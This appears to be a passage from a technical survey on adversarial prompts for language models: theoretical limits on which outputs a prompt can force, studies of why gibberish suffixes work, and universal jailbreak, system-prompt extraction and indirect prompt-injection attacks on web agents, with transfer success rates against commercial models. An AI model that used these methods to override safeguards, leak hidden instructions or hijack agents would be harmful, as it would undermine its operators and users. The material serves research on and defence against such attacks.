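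(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

Because the length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, making a behaviour much rarer gives only slightly more protection against it. Suppose α is e⁻¹⁸, or about one in 66 million, and β is 5. After three sentences the odds are about 20 to 1 against the bad component, but after four they are about 7 to 1 in its favour. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. The values of α and β used here fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for models in the LLaMA family, 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β.

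The paper also reports a test on LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The real P₋ can't be extracted from a model, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and used text sampled from it as the prompt. The chat model began to misbehave after roughly three sentences, as the theory predicted, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The paper also proves that picking the best of n answers doesn't prevent the attack, since the attacker needs only (log n)/β more sentences.

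Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be about five times higher for the chat model than for the model before alignment. They conjecture that alignment makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. If so, the higher β would offset some of the protection from a smaller α.

The argument depends on whether a real chat model acts like this mixture. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so writing P as a mixture assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that the parts remain distinct however long the text grows. If the difference between them shrinks, the required length can grow faster than the formula predicts. Wolf and colleagues can still prove a result if the difference shrinks slowly, but not if it shrinks quickly.

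The mixture also treats the whole conversation as text from one source. A chat model could instead learn that hostile sentences in the user's turn are not evidence of how the assistant writes, so a bigoted quotation from the user would not make the assistant's replies bigoted. The test on LLaMA-2 worked even though it used that model's chat format, but this is only one model from 2023, and newer models may separate the two roles better.

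The theorem covers only the next sentence, so a model could write one bad sentence and then correct itself. It also requires a component that keeps behaving badly after any prompt, which is a stronger condition than the positive probability that softmax gives every sentence.

That last requirement makes the theorem hard to use for exact strings. If the target sentence scored −1 and every other sentence scored +1, the bad component would have to output the target after almost every prompt, so a typical text sampled from it would repeat the target over and over. The prompt that the proof constructs would therefore contain the target several times, and the attack would amount to copying.

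### What one attention layer cannot do

*What's the Magic Word?* proves a theorem that identifies outputs that no prompt of a given length can produce, which existence results do not do. The theorem is about self-attention, the only part of a transformer layer through which one token's vector affects another's. A suffix can therefore affect the answer only through self-attention.

The theorem considers a single attention layer with m fixed context vectors and k control vectors that the attacker chooses. At each context position, the layer outputs a weighted average of contributions from all the vectors. To obtain a desired output y*, the control vectors have to cancel whatever part of the context's contribution points in a different direction. Let c be the length of that part when there are no control vectors. If at any position

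c > k·γ

then no choice of k control vectors produces y*. (This γ is unrelated to the score in the theorem by Wolf and colleagues.) Its value is

γ = e^a · σ · M / g

A control vector has length at most M, and the layer can stretch it by a factor of at most σ when computing its contribution, so one control vector contributes at most σM. Attention gives each vector a positive weight, then divides by the total weight. A control vector's weight is at most e^a, and the context's total weight is g. Each additional control token can add the same maximum influence, so the limit grows in proportion to k. With c = 12 and γ = 2, the theorem rules out prompts of up to five tokens. It doesn't rule out six, though six may still be too few.

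The limit can allow the attacker a lot of influence because it contains an exponential. If a = 10 and the context has a total weight of 20, a single control vector could take up to 99.9 per cent of the attention. The theorem can exclude an output only if c exceeds kγ. If control vectors may be as long as context vectors, the context's contribution is at most σM, so c can exceed kγ only if g is greater than k·e^a. Since g is a sum of m weights, none larger than e^a, the theorem can exclude outputs only for prompts with fewer tokens than the context, and it may exclude nothing even for those.

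A complete model also contains residual connections, MLPs and dozens of further layers. An output vector that one layer can't produce may not be needed, because many different vectors lead to the same next token, and later layers may make up for what an earlier one can't do. A restriction on one layer therefore doesn't show that the whole model can't output a particular text. *What's the Magic Word?* lists extending the theorem to complete transformer blocks as an open problem. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes prompt searches as giving a lower bound on what is reachable, and the theorem as giving an upper bound for self-attention. The gap between these bounds is wide because the first concerns whole models and the second a single layer.

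### Strings that no prompt produces

The clearest exceptions come from the model's last step. The output layer stores a row of numbers w for each token and computes the token's logit as the product w·x, where x is the final vector. Some models also add a constant called a bias, which this example leaves out. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with two numbers per row: (2, 0), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) and (0, 0). The fourth row is the average of the other three, so the fourth logit is always the average of the other three. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers it comes from, so the fourth token never ranks first on its own, whatever the rest of the network does.

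In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call a token unargmaxable if no final vector can give it the highest score. Without a bias, this happens when the token's row in the output matrix lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, as a point can lie inside a triangle formed by three others. Such tokens can exist because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the final vector has dimensions. A bias can change which tokens are affected, and it can also leave a token with the highest score only for vectors that the model never produces.

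For each token, the researchers looked for a vector that made it rank first. If a quick search failed, they solved a system of inequalities that either yielded such a vector or proved the token unargmaxable. They found no unargmaxable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, and those 13 all came from one collection. Most of the 427 unargmaxable tokens were single characters or odd fragments such as "erecti".

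Tokens that can never rank first are rare because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for every row to extend further than the others in some direction. According to Grivas and colleagues, a randomly filled output layer with 10,000 tokens should have no such tokens once its rows contain about 30 numbers. Even two numbers per row can be enough if all the rows lie on a circle, because each token then ranks first when x points towards its row. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that short rows restrict which complete probability distributions a model can express, but need not restrict which token comes first.

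Compressing a model can create new exceptions. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) examined Llama and Qwen2.5 models after rounding their weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory. With a simple rounding method, some tokens that could previously rank first no longer could, in every case because of an exact collision. Presumably rounding had made two tokens' rows identical, so the tokens always tied and greedy decoding always chose the same one. The affected tokens included reserved control tokens and some Thai and Arabic ones. The tokenizer produced none of them on the paper's test text.

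Greedy decoding can't print a token sequence that contains an unargmaxable token. With plain sampling, such a token never has a probability above one half, because some other token is always at least as likely. The model may still be able to write the same characters with other tokens, for example "erect" followed by "i". Grivas and colleagues note that even a token the output layer can rank first may be hard to produce if the earlier layers rarely or never generate the required vector.

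Prompt length excludes far more strings than the output layer does. By the counting limit, most random strings have no prompt shorter than themselves. The prompt and answer must also fit together in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle. If the window holds K tokens, a target of m tokens leaves room for K − m prompt tokens, so once m is larger than K/2, there are too few prompts for most targets of that length. Asking the model to copy the target works for lengths up to almost K/2, because the window must hold the target twice, along with the request. With LLaMA-2's window of 4,096 tokens, a model that copied perfectly could output nearly every string of up to about 2,000 tokens, but almost no random string longer than 2,048 tokens has a prompt.

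Restricting the tokens in the prompt lowers the limit further. With only two different tokens, an attacker could write about 10¹²³³ prompts that fit in LLaMA-2's window. There are about 10¹³⁵¹ strings of 300 tokens, so almost all of them would be unreachable. A restriction that excludes the target's own tokens can also prevent direct copying, but other prompts may still work, as the web address forced with Chinese characters shows.

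Cheng and colleagues report that language models often can't reach every value of even simple properties of their output, which would suggest many more exceptions. They call controllability "surprisingly fragile". However, they estimate what is reachable by sampling prompts at random. For a property with ten possible values, about 530 samples are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, every value that appears in at least 1 per cent of answers. Rarer values may go unnoticed, and random sampling would miss a prompt like an adversarial suffix. The method also needs at least as many samples as there are possible outcomes, which is 10¹⁹ for nineteen-digit strings.

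### Which results carry over to text

Every text prompt corresponds to a sequence of vectors, but these make up very few of the possible sequences. A proof that no vectors up to a certain norm can force an output also rules out real tokens whose vectors are within that norm. A proof that some vector can force the output doesn't show that a token can, because the vector may not match any token.

| Result | Input it covers | What it establishes | Main condition |
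|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Text | Almost any string of up to about half the window has a prompt | The model complies and copies accurately |
| Surjectivity (Jiang and Haghtalab) | Vectors only | Every sequence of output vectors has an input | A free vector at every position, and no generation |
| Mixture theorem (Wolf and colleagues) | Text | Some prompt brings out a rare behaviour | A distinct component that stays bad |
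| Self-attention control theorem (*What's the Magic Word?*) | Vectors of limited length, including tokens | One layer can't produce certain outputs | Fewer control tokens than context tokens |
| Unargmaxable tokens (Grivas and colleagues) | Vectors and text | Certain tokens never rank first | Greedy decoding |
| Counting limit | Text | Most random strings have no shorter prompt | None beyond one output per prompt |

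For text, the main reason to think that nearly every string has a prompt that produces it is that models can copy text from their prompts, which researchers can test on any model they can run. The surjectivity theorem shows that pre-layer normalization never puts an output vector out of reach of an attacker who can insert vectors directly. Some systems that convert images into vectors allow this, but someone typing into a chat window can't do it.

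## What the gibberish does inside the model

There are two common explanations for why an adversarial suffix works even though people can't read it. One is that its tokens have a hidden meaning, which the model decodes much as it decodes ordinary text. The other is that the tokens have no meaning, and the search keeps them only because they push the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into a state that leads it to output the target string.

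The readings overlap, because a plain instruction also works by changing activations. They differ on whether a token has roughly the same effect in the suffix as in a normal sentence. If it does, replacing it with a word of similar meaning should barely weaken the suffix, and people who know the target string should be able to guess which tokens matter. If the steering is accidental, there is no reason to expect either result.

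### Patterns in optimized strings

Geiping and colleagues examined suffixes made for many goals, including forcing a chosen string, obtaining a refund and leaking the system prompt, and found recurring kinds of material. Code was especially common, in the form of typesetting commands, function names and rewrite rules. A model trained on both code and conversation may continue such a fragment as if completing a program, with less influence from its training in polite conversation. Other suffixes switched language halfway, often to German, Russian or Chinese. The refund suffixes also contained calls to act, such as "respond Yes", and the names of invented people who seem to be giving orders.

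Many suffixes contained unclosed brackets or quotation marks. Because a chat model continues the whole conversation as one sequence, it is likely to follow an open bracket with more bracketed text and then a closing bracket. In many examples the model wrote the target, closed the bracket and went back to its usual manner, sometimes with an objection to the words it had just produced. Geiping and colleagues call this "role hacking", because the model seems to continue the user's text instead of answering it. Some suffixes also contained a piece of the marker that LLaMA-2 uses to separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

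The search also kept choosing "glitch tokens", which are left over from building the vocabulary. Developers build a vocabulary by collecting strings that are frequent in a sample of text. If the sample contains the same scrap of a web page thousands of times, that scrap gets its own token. If the token is then rare in the training data, the model learns little about it. The best-known case, "SolidGoldMagikarp", made GPT-3 behave bizarrely. In LLaMA-2, Geiping and colleagues found "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files"), "oreferrer", "Webachiv" and a few others. They noticed these tokens because they appeared so often in suffixes, without having inspected the vocabulary for them. The first reading doesn't easily explain why a token with hardly any learned meaning would be chosen, although its frequency alone doesn't show how much it contributes.

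Geiping and colleagues tested whether any of these patterns is necessary by restricting the tokens that the search could use. The attack aimed to make LLaMA-2 repeat a hidden system prompt, not a fixed string. Suffixes without brackets, dots and programming keywords still worked, but less often. Suffixes made only of non-alphabetic or only of non-Latin tokens did slightly better than ordinary ASCII ones. A suffix of Chinese characters scored 63 per cent, compared with 69 and 73 per cent for two ASCII examples. The researchers saw no evidence that any of the patterns is necessary.

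The test suggests that brackets and punctuation help. Removing about 1,400 code-related tokens from the ASCII set lowered the success rate, while a set of only 1,582 non-alphabetic tokens gave a slightly higher one. But the test removes one pattern at a time, so others remain. The non-alphabetic suffixes are full of brackets. The Chinese suffix has none, but it contains words for "this passage", "write" and "original text", which suit a request to repeat something. The Chinese text that forced the model to output a web address is better evidence of steering, because Chinese speakers can't understand it and it contains neither code nor brackets.

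### Traces of the target

Cherepanova and Zou made 20-token prompts for fixed target sentences. Only about two of the tokens in a prompt also occurred in its target, but others indicated the sentence's source. When the target was the opening of a Wikipedia article, prompts for Vicuna-7B often contained "Wikipedia", "ipedia" or "wiki", though none of the target sentences contains these terms. Prompts for news titles sometimes contained "news" or "title". Such a token plausibly makes text in that style more likely, as it would in ordinary writing, but it can't determine which sentence follows.

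The gibberish prompts as a whole were as hard for LLaMA-2-7B to predict as random tokens, but Cherepanova and Zou found some structure in them by measuring conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token given the previous token. Conditional entropy was 13.35 for random tokens, 13.08 for gibberish prompts and 12.06 for natural prompts. The difference between gibberish and random tokens is small but far larger than the variation from resampling, about 0.003.

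That difference could arise without anything like grammar. If the search prefers some tokens, such as brackets, the next token is easier to guess even when the order is random. Comparing the prompts with shuffled copies would separate the two effects. The values are also surprisingly high. If a token occurs n times, the measured uncertainty about what follows it is at most log₂ n bits, so 13 bits would require a typical token to occur more than 8,000 times. The 800 prompts for one model contain only 16,000 tokens. Cherepanova and Zou may have smoothed their counts or measured the entropy of token pairs.

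They also compared the model's last hidden state, the final vector it computes, at the last token of each prompt. They used UMAP to reduce these vectors to points on a plane, keeping similar vectors close together where possible. For LLaMA-2, gibberish, natural and random prompts formed separate clusters, and prompts found with AutoPrompt landed in the same cluster as those found with GCG. For Vicuna, the gibberish lay between the natural and the random prompts. So the model processes successful gibberish differently from random tokens. But the model uses the last hidden state to choose its next token, so the clusters may partly reflect different answers. Random strings usually lead to a reply that the message makes no sense, while successful gibberish leads to the target string.

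LLaMA-2 had a lower loss after gibberish than after a plain request to repeat the target. On Vicuna, the plain request gave the lower loss in every case except harmful strings on the 7B model. Gibberish beat the plain request mainly on the model that was less inclined to follow the request literally, so it is not a better way to give instructions in general.

### Narrow solutions

Small changes usually break a working prompt. Cherepanova and Zou removed, replaced or rearranged randomly chosen tokens in successful prompts. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70 per cent of the prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90 per cent. Rearranging tokens broke slightly fewer, but moving four or more still broke over 95 per cent. Removing all the punctuation broke 97 per cent, a weakness that input checks can exploit. Most of the LLaMA-2 prompts contain punctuation, and removing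 it often changes several tokens at once, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't show that punctuation has a special role.

A 20-token prompt on LLaMA-2 has about 640,000 neighbours, meaning prompts that differ from it in one token. In these results, most neighbours of a successful prompt fail, so the solution lies in a narrow pit in the loss rather than a broad valley. GCG can still find it because the search tests hundreds of neighbours at each step and needs only one with a lower loss.

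Counting exact matches probably exaggerates how sharply the loss rises when a prompt is changed. Under greedy decoding, the output changes as soon as one target token is no longer the most likely. The average loss for Wikipedia sentences on LLaMA-2-7B was 0.60 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 55 per cent, so some target tokens were probably only just ahead, and a slight rise in the loss could break the match. Cherepanova and Zou report how many prompts survived each change but not how far the loss rose. A longer search that pushed the loss closer to zero might produce sturdier prompts.

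Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined the neighbours in more detail. They too studied fixed target strings, mostly on base models, which have had no chat training. For Pythia-6.9B they used 208 targets of about eight tokens each, all of them the model's own continuations of Wikipedia passages. They then used a variant of GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that produced each target.

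They first deleted every token they could without changing the output. At least one token was unnecessary in 73 per cent of the prompts, and about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. This fits the earlier result, because deleting a token at random should then break the prompt about 80 per cent of the time. Many of the unnecessary tokens are probably there because the search produces prompts of a fixed length.

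They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. On average, 303 of the replacements (about 3 per cent) left the output unchanged, though for half of the tokens the number was 15 or fewer. A few tokens with many working replacements raised the average. With around eight tokens left in a prompt, there are still more than two thousand variants that differ by one token and produce the same output, so each target has a great many solutions.

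Chat training seems to make unnecessary tokens less common. On the base model OLMo-7B, 60 per cent of prompts had one, compared with 27 per cent on the version trained to follow instructions.

### Evidence for hidden meaning

The replacement experiment also provides the best evidence that some of the tokens have meaning. Rakotonirina and colleagues divide the tokens into keywords and fillers. A keyword has few working substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Hundreds of unrelated tokens can replace a filler, but deleting it makes the prompt fail. The four researchers also looked at the prompt and the output and marked the tokens they thought important. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others.

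Some replacements changed the output in a sensible way. Replacing "mushrooms" with "face" in one prompt turned a phrase about the colour of a mushroom into one about the colour of a face. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in another changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. This tendency was weak, however. When a replacement changed exactly one word of the output, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

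The last token of the prompt mattered most. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the gibberish never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair of the last prompt token and the first output token is about as common as pairs in normal text. Ordinary Wikipedia passages gave similar results in the same tests. On average, 61 per cent of their tokens could be removed without changing the output, and their last token was also the hardest to replace. Rakotonirina and colleagues infer that optimized prompts result from the way language models process text in general.

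The order of the tokens in their prompts matters as well as the keywords, since shuffling all the tokens except the last almost always destroyed the output. The findings may not extend to the nineteen digits, for two reasons. Every target was a sentence the model already wrote after some natural passage, so it had a topic that keywords could suggest, while random digits have none. And in a chat, formatting tokens separate the suffix from the answer, so the last suffix token can't lead straight into the target.

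In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tried to find gibberish that matched an ordinary prompt's whole distribution of answers, rather than gibberish that forced a fixed string or a jailbreak. They sampled 100 answers to the prompt and searched for gibberish that made all of them likely. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the gibberish had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4 guessed the question "What leads to the creation of new stars?" from the sampled answers, and its guess had a divergence of 16.3.

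That gibberish contained the words "of stars", and other twins also kept pieces of the original prompt. Some of these pieces may come from GPT-4's guess, which was the starting point for the most successful searches. Many twins also worked on other models, which is easier to explain if the models process the tokens in similar ways than if each search exploits a quirk of one model.

An experiment by Melamed and colleagues contradicts the idea that only a few keywords in a gibberish twin affect the model. Replacing a single token with a marker for an unknown word generally changed the model's behaviour more for a twin than for the natural prompt, so even tokens that look irrelevant contribute. Shuffling the tokens affected twins less than the original prompts in Pythia models and more in Mistral, with no clear difference in Vicuna.

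In a similar experiment, Geiping and colleagues blocked the tokens for "Sam Altman" and searched for a substitute that would have the same effect in a request for a joke. LLaMA-2-13b-chat responded with a joke about Altman. The substitute began with "SAam", so the search had partly respelled the name.

The strongest claim for hidden meaning comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for noisy versions of ordinary sentences that models could translate back into the original. The search targets a fixed sentence, but the prompt asks for a translation and starts from the sentence's own words, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks. It therefore tests how well models understand scrambled text, and provides little evidence about forcing arbitrary strings or about jailbreaks.

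Models could then answer questions about the noisy text, which contained facts about invented things so that the answers could not come from memory. Five models not used in the search answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly from natural text, 80 per cent from the optimized noise and 54 per cent from the shuffled starting text. On simple arithmetic problems the figures were 88, 54 and 27 per cent. The search had made the text easier for models to use, though no easier for people to read.

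Duan and colleagues suggest that models pick out the relevant words and work out their order. Deleting a word from the original sentence usually changed the model's final vector more than deleting noise did. The vectors for noisy and natural versions also became more alike once the model had read the question, so the context helped settle the meaning. However, the noisy versions keep many of the original words, and the method worked much worse when the researchers excluded those words. This suggests that most of the meaning was not very well hidden in the first place.

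### Evidence for accidental steering

Three of the four researchers behind *Evil twins are not that evil* had earlier reached a conclusion closer to the second reading in *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023). That paper compared human and machine-made prompts for retrieving facts, such as which continent a place is on. It did not test fixed strings or jailbreaks, and its models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, were small. On OPT-1.3b, five-token AutoPrompt prompts retrieved the right answer 46 per cent of the time and human prompts 29 per cent.

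Human prompts and AutoPrompt prompts activated largely different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds using the activations at any layer. Units typical of human prompts responded mostly to normal words. In the smaller model, many units typical of AutoPrompt prompts responded to programming terms and punctuation, which have no obvious connection with geography.

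Kervadec and colleagues suppose that these pathways arose as side effects of training, since the training data is very unlikely to have contained such prompts. They also give evidence to suggest that the pathways aren't purely accidental. The same units took part in many different tasks, and AutoPrompt found almost no prompts that worked on copies of OPT-1.3b with random, untrained weights. The prompts therefore depend on something the model learned, even if nobody intended it to. Different activations don't prove that the prompts are meaningless, because a change of subject or language would presumably also activate different units.

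Later work found a similar separation in models trained to follow instructions. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied optimized prompts in general and found that a small subset of activations distinguishes them from natural ones. The optimized prompts consisted mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in the training data. They took similar paths through models from several families, which suggests that they don't each exploit a separate accident.

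Akar tested steering more directly, again without a fixed target string, by using suffixes to make a model answer in German. The suffixes imitate the activations produced by adding a steering vector, which is the average difference between the model's activations on German texts and on their English counterparts. They worked almost as well as the vector, so input tokens can imitate a direct intervention inside the network. The suffixes could still be meaningful, since the words "answer in German" presumably move the activations in a similar direction.

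A suffix may steer the model through attention. For jailbreaks, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes dominate attention at the last few positions before the answer begins, but Eddoubi and colleagues found that this pattern depends on the tokens' position, so the explanation is incomplete. Neither paper examined suffixes that force an exact string.

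Gibberish that nobody has optimized token by token seems to give much coarser control. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), which tested models as recent as Qwen3.5-27B, used a language model to write nonsense prompts made of digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants. Some of these raised or lowered accuracy on test questions as much as coherent but irrelevant prompts did, but none reliably made a model choose option A. The paper concludes that forcing a highly specific output requires coherent language. The digits experiment contradicts that as a general rule. The results probably differ because GCG checks how each candidate token affects the exact target.

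For ordinary sentences, the evidence favours a mixture of two effects. Keywords and labels such as "wiki" suggest a topic and a style, and the other tokens raise the probability of the particular wording in ways nobody has explained. Steering probably accounts for more of the effect when the target has no topic, as with random digits, or when the allowed tokens can't spell any part of it, as with the Chinese text and the web address. The studies of mechanism hardly cover such targets. Changing single tokens in a suffix that forces a row of digits would help show how it works. If each change altered one digit in a predictable way, the suffix would contain a code that the model decodes. If every change disrupted the whole row, accidental steering would be the better explanation.

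## One suffix for many contexts and many models

A suffix found for one conversation may fail when a single word of the system prompt changes. An attacker who plants a suffix on a web page can't know what instructions a model will have received before it reads the page, so the suffix has to be context-universal, meaning that it works after many different prompts. If the model's weights are secret, the attacker also needs a suffix that was found on another model and transfers to this one.

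### Averaging the loss

The search now minimizes the average loss over n sampled contexts instead of the loss in a single one:

L̄(s) = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | c₁⁽ʲ⁾, s, c₂⁽ʲ⁾)

The suffix s is the same in every term. The target tⱼ is also the same if the attacker wants a fixed string, but it can vary with the context. To cover several models, the program also averages over them, computing p with each model's weights.

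GCG needs only small changes to minimize this average. Geiping and colleagues sampled 8 to 32 contexts per step and tested every candidate on the same contexts. With 512 candidates and 16 contexts, one step takes 8,192 evaluations. Zou and colleagues limited the size of each prompt's slopes so that no prompt dominated the sum. They also started with one prompt and added another only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using every prompt from the start. Models with different tokenizers are harder to combine because their slopes are for different vocabularies and can't be added directly.

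A suffix can have a low average loss and still fail in some contexts. An average loss of 0.1 over 25 contexts can mean a loss of 0.1 in every context, or almost zero in 24 of them and 2.5 in the other, where the target has a probability of only about 8 per cent. The suffix may also depend on accidental features of the sampled contexts, so a fair test measures how often it succeeds in contexts that the search never used.

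Fewer suffixes work in every context than in a single one, and they are harder to search for. A token swap that lowers the loss by 2 in one context may raise it by 3 in another, so the program has to reject it. *SEAL* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, first finds a separate trigger for each context and then merges them. It gives an upper bound on the damage from sharing a token across contexts, which grows as the contexts' gradients differ more.

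Adding contexts doesn't increase the amount of information in a fixed target string, so a counting argument doesn't require a longer suffix. In Fort's experiment, capacity shrank with the number of contexts because each context had its own target. Extra tokens may still help the suffix outweigh the output that each context makes likely. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) found longer triggers more effective, according to *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023). Nobody seems to have measured how fast the required length grows with the number of contexts. An attacker can also make the problem easier by choosing a simpler target.

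### Fixed strings in many contexts

The simplest target is a single token, such as the one that ends a reply. Geiping and colleagues drew random contexts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and searched for a 16-token suffix that would make LLaMA-2-7b-chat end its reply immediately in any context. They found one made of ASCII tokens and another made only of non-alphabetic tokens. They suggest that such suffixes could interrupt an AI agent's work, or even stop an agent that had escaped control. Other suffixes made the model refuse regardless of context. This is probably an easy target too, because LLaMA-2 refuses readily.

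Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, tested longer targets, which were browser commands such as one that closes the tab. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to operate a web browser and placed the adversarial tokens in the code of the page it was reading. For each of five real websites, they optimized one sequence of tokens over 25 user instructions and tested it on 200 others. The lowest success rate on any site was 83 per cent.

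An attack succeeded if the browser ran the intended command. On a chess site, the model often wrote double quotation marks where the target had single ones. The command still worked, so the success rate was much higher than the rate of exact matches.

Triggers transferred less well to new websites than to new instructions. A trigger meant to make the agent reveal login details worked on seven of the eight login pages used in the search, but on only three of eleven new ones. On three other new pages, it extracted either the username or the password. A search over more than eight pages might have produced a more general trigger.

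Johnson and colleagues found that some failures occurred when the user's instruction had one obvious response, such as clicking a particular logo. In others, the model began to reason aloud, as its instructions suggested, with a phrase like "To achieve the goal of". In both cases another continuation was already very likely. For example, if a trigger raises the logit of the target's first token by 8 relative to other tokens, the target will overtake a token that was 5 logits ahead but not one that was 10 ahead.

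### Suffixes that trigger a procedure

Suffixes that make a model repeat its system prompt have a different target in every context, because tⱼ is the system prompt itself. Geiping and colleagues tested them on new system prompts, each with an added order never to reveal the instructions. They scored the suffixes by average overlap with the system prompt, not by the share of exact copies. Most scored between roughly 60 and 90 per cent on LLaMA-2, depending on the model's size and the allowed tokens. The best scores were 90 per cent on the 7B model and 62 per cent on the 13B model. A suffix for Vicuna-13B scored 40 per cent. When the suffix also had to make the model pass the copied text to an email tool, the score on the 7B model was 55 per cent.

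Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, counted exact copies of system prompts, ignoring punctuation. Their search first optimizes queries to make the model output the opening tokens of each system prompt, then lengthens the target in stages, because a model that has started to copy a text tends to continue. The attack can also compare the answers to several optimized queries and keep the longest text they share. Across five models and five sets of system prompts, it recovered an average of 82 per cent of the prompts exactly. On LLaMA-2, queries of 16 tokens recovered 92 per cent of one set, whose system prompts averaged 190 tokens.

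Suffixes like these only start a procedure, in this case copying from the context. *Neural Exec* (2024) defines universality in a similarly broad way. Its triggers surround an instruction the attacker has planted and are meant to make the model follow it, whatever the instruction is and whatever else the prompt contains.

Universal jailbreak suffixes also resemble procedures, because the affirmative opening that Zou and colleagues used as a target repeats the subject of the user's request and so changes with each request. They optimized one suffix over 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98 per cent with Vicuna-7B and 84 per cent with LLaMA-2-7b-chat. A separate search for each request achieved only 56 per cent with LLaMA-2. The universal search probably did better partly because it tests each candidate on many requests and so uses far more computation. But the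 result also suggests that a suffix for many contexts isn't always harder to find when any complying answer will do.

### Evidence that jailbreaks transfer

Zou and colleagues also tested whether suffixes made on open models would jailbreak closed ones. They optimized two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. All four models are derived from LLaMA. The table gives the percentage of 388 new harmful requests that each closed model answered.

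| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request, asking for "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

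The last row gives the combined success rate of four suffixes, three short ones and a long one made by joining them. This rate can be much higher than that of any single suffix. For example, four suffixes that each worked independently on 40 per cent of requests would together work on 87 per cent. The PaLM-2 figures are also inflated because each prompt had eight tries. Even so, single suffixes did much better than plain requests on every model except Claude 2.

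A longer search didn't always improve transfer. In the first half of the run, the loss on the open models fell and success on the closed models rose. Later the loss fell only slightly and success on the closed models declined, which suggests that the search was fitting the suffix to peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco.

### Evidence that they often don't

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment with the same three combinations of source models and with 13 open target models. They optimized three 20-token suffixes for each combination and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. On Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-7b-chat and Starling-7B-β, the average increase was zero. Some suffixes did transfer to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B.

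Optimizing suffixes on the more resistant models didn't help. Suffixes made for LLaMA-2-7b-chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Some hardly worked even on the model they were made for, and the three made for LLaMA-2-13b-chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find a transferable suffix for the resistant models, not that none exists. The published version of their paper has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), and in its abstract they describe transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

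The two groups disagree partly because they measured success differently. Zou and colleagues emphasized results for the best suffix, or counted a success if any of several suffixes worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes and subtracted the success rate without a suffix. Meade and colleagues also used a language model to judge answers instead of searching for particular phrases, and chose a more varied set of requests.

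Transfer was also uneven in more recent tests. Eddoubi and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 harmful requests on five open models, then tried the resulting tokens on the others. The table gives success rates in per cent for tokens optimized as suffixes. An attack counted as successful if it worked with the tokens either before or after the request.

| Source model | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
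|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 12 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 46 | 43 | 0 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 13 | 1 | 94 | 0 | 63 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 25 | 5 | 59 | 41 | 73 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12 | 1 | 44 | 0 | 97 |

Whether a suffix transfers depends more on the target model than on the model it was made on. No suffix from another model worked on LLaMA-2, but suffixes from every source model had many successes on Vicuna. Some of those successes may not have needed a suffix, since Meade and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests without one.

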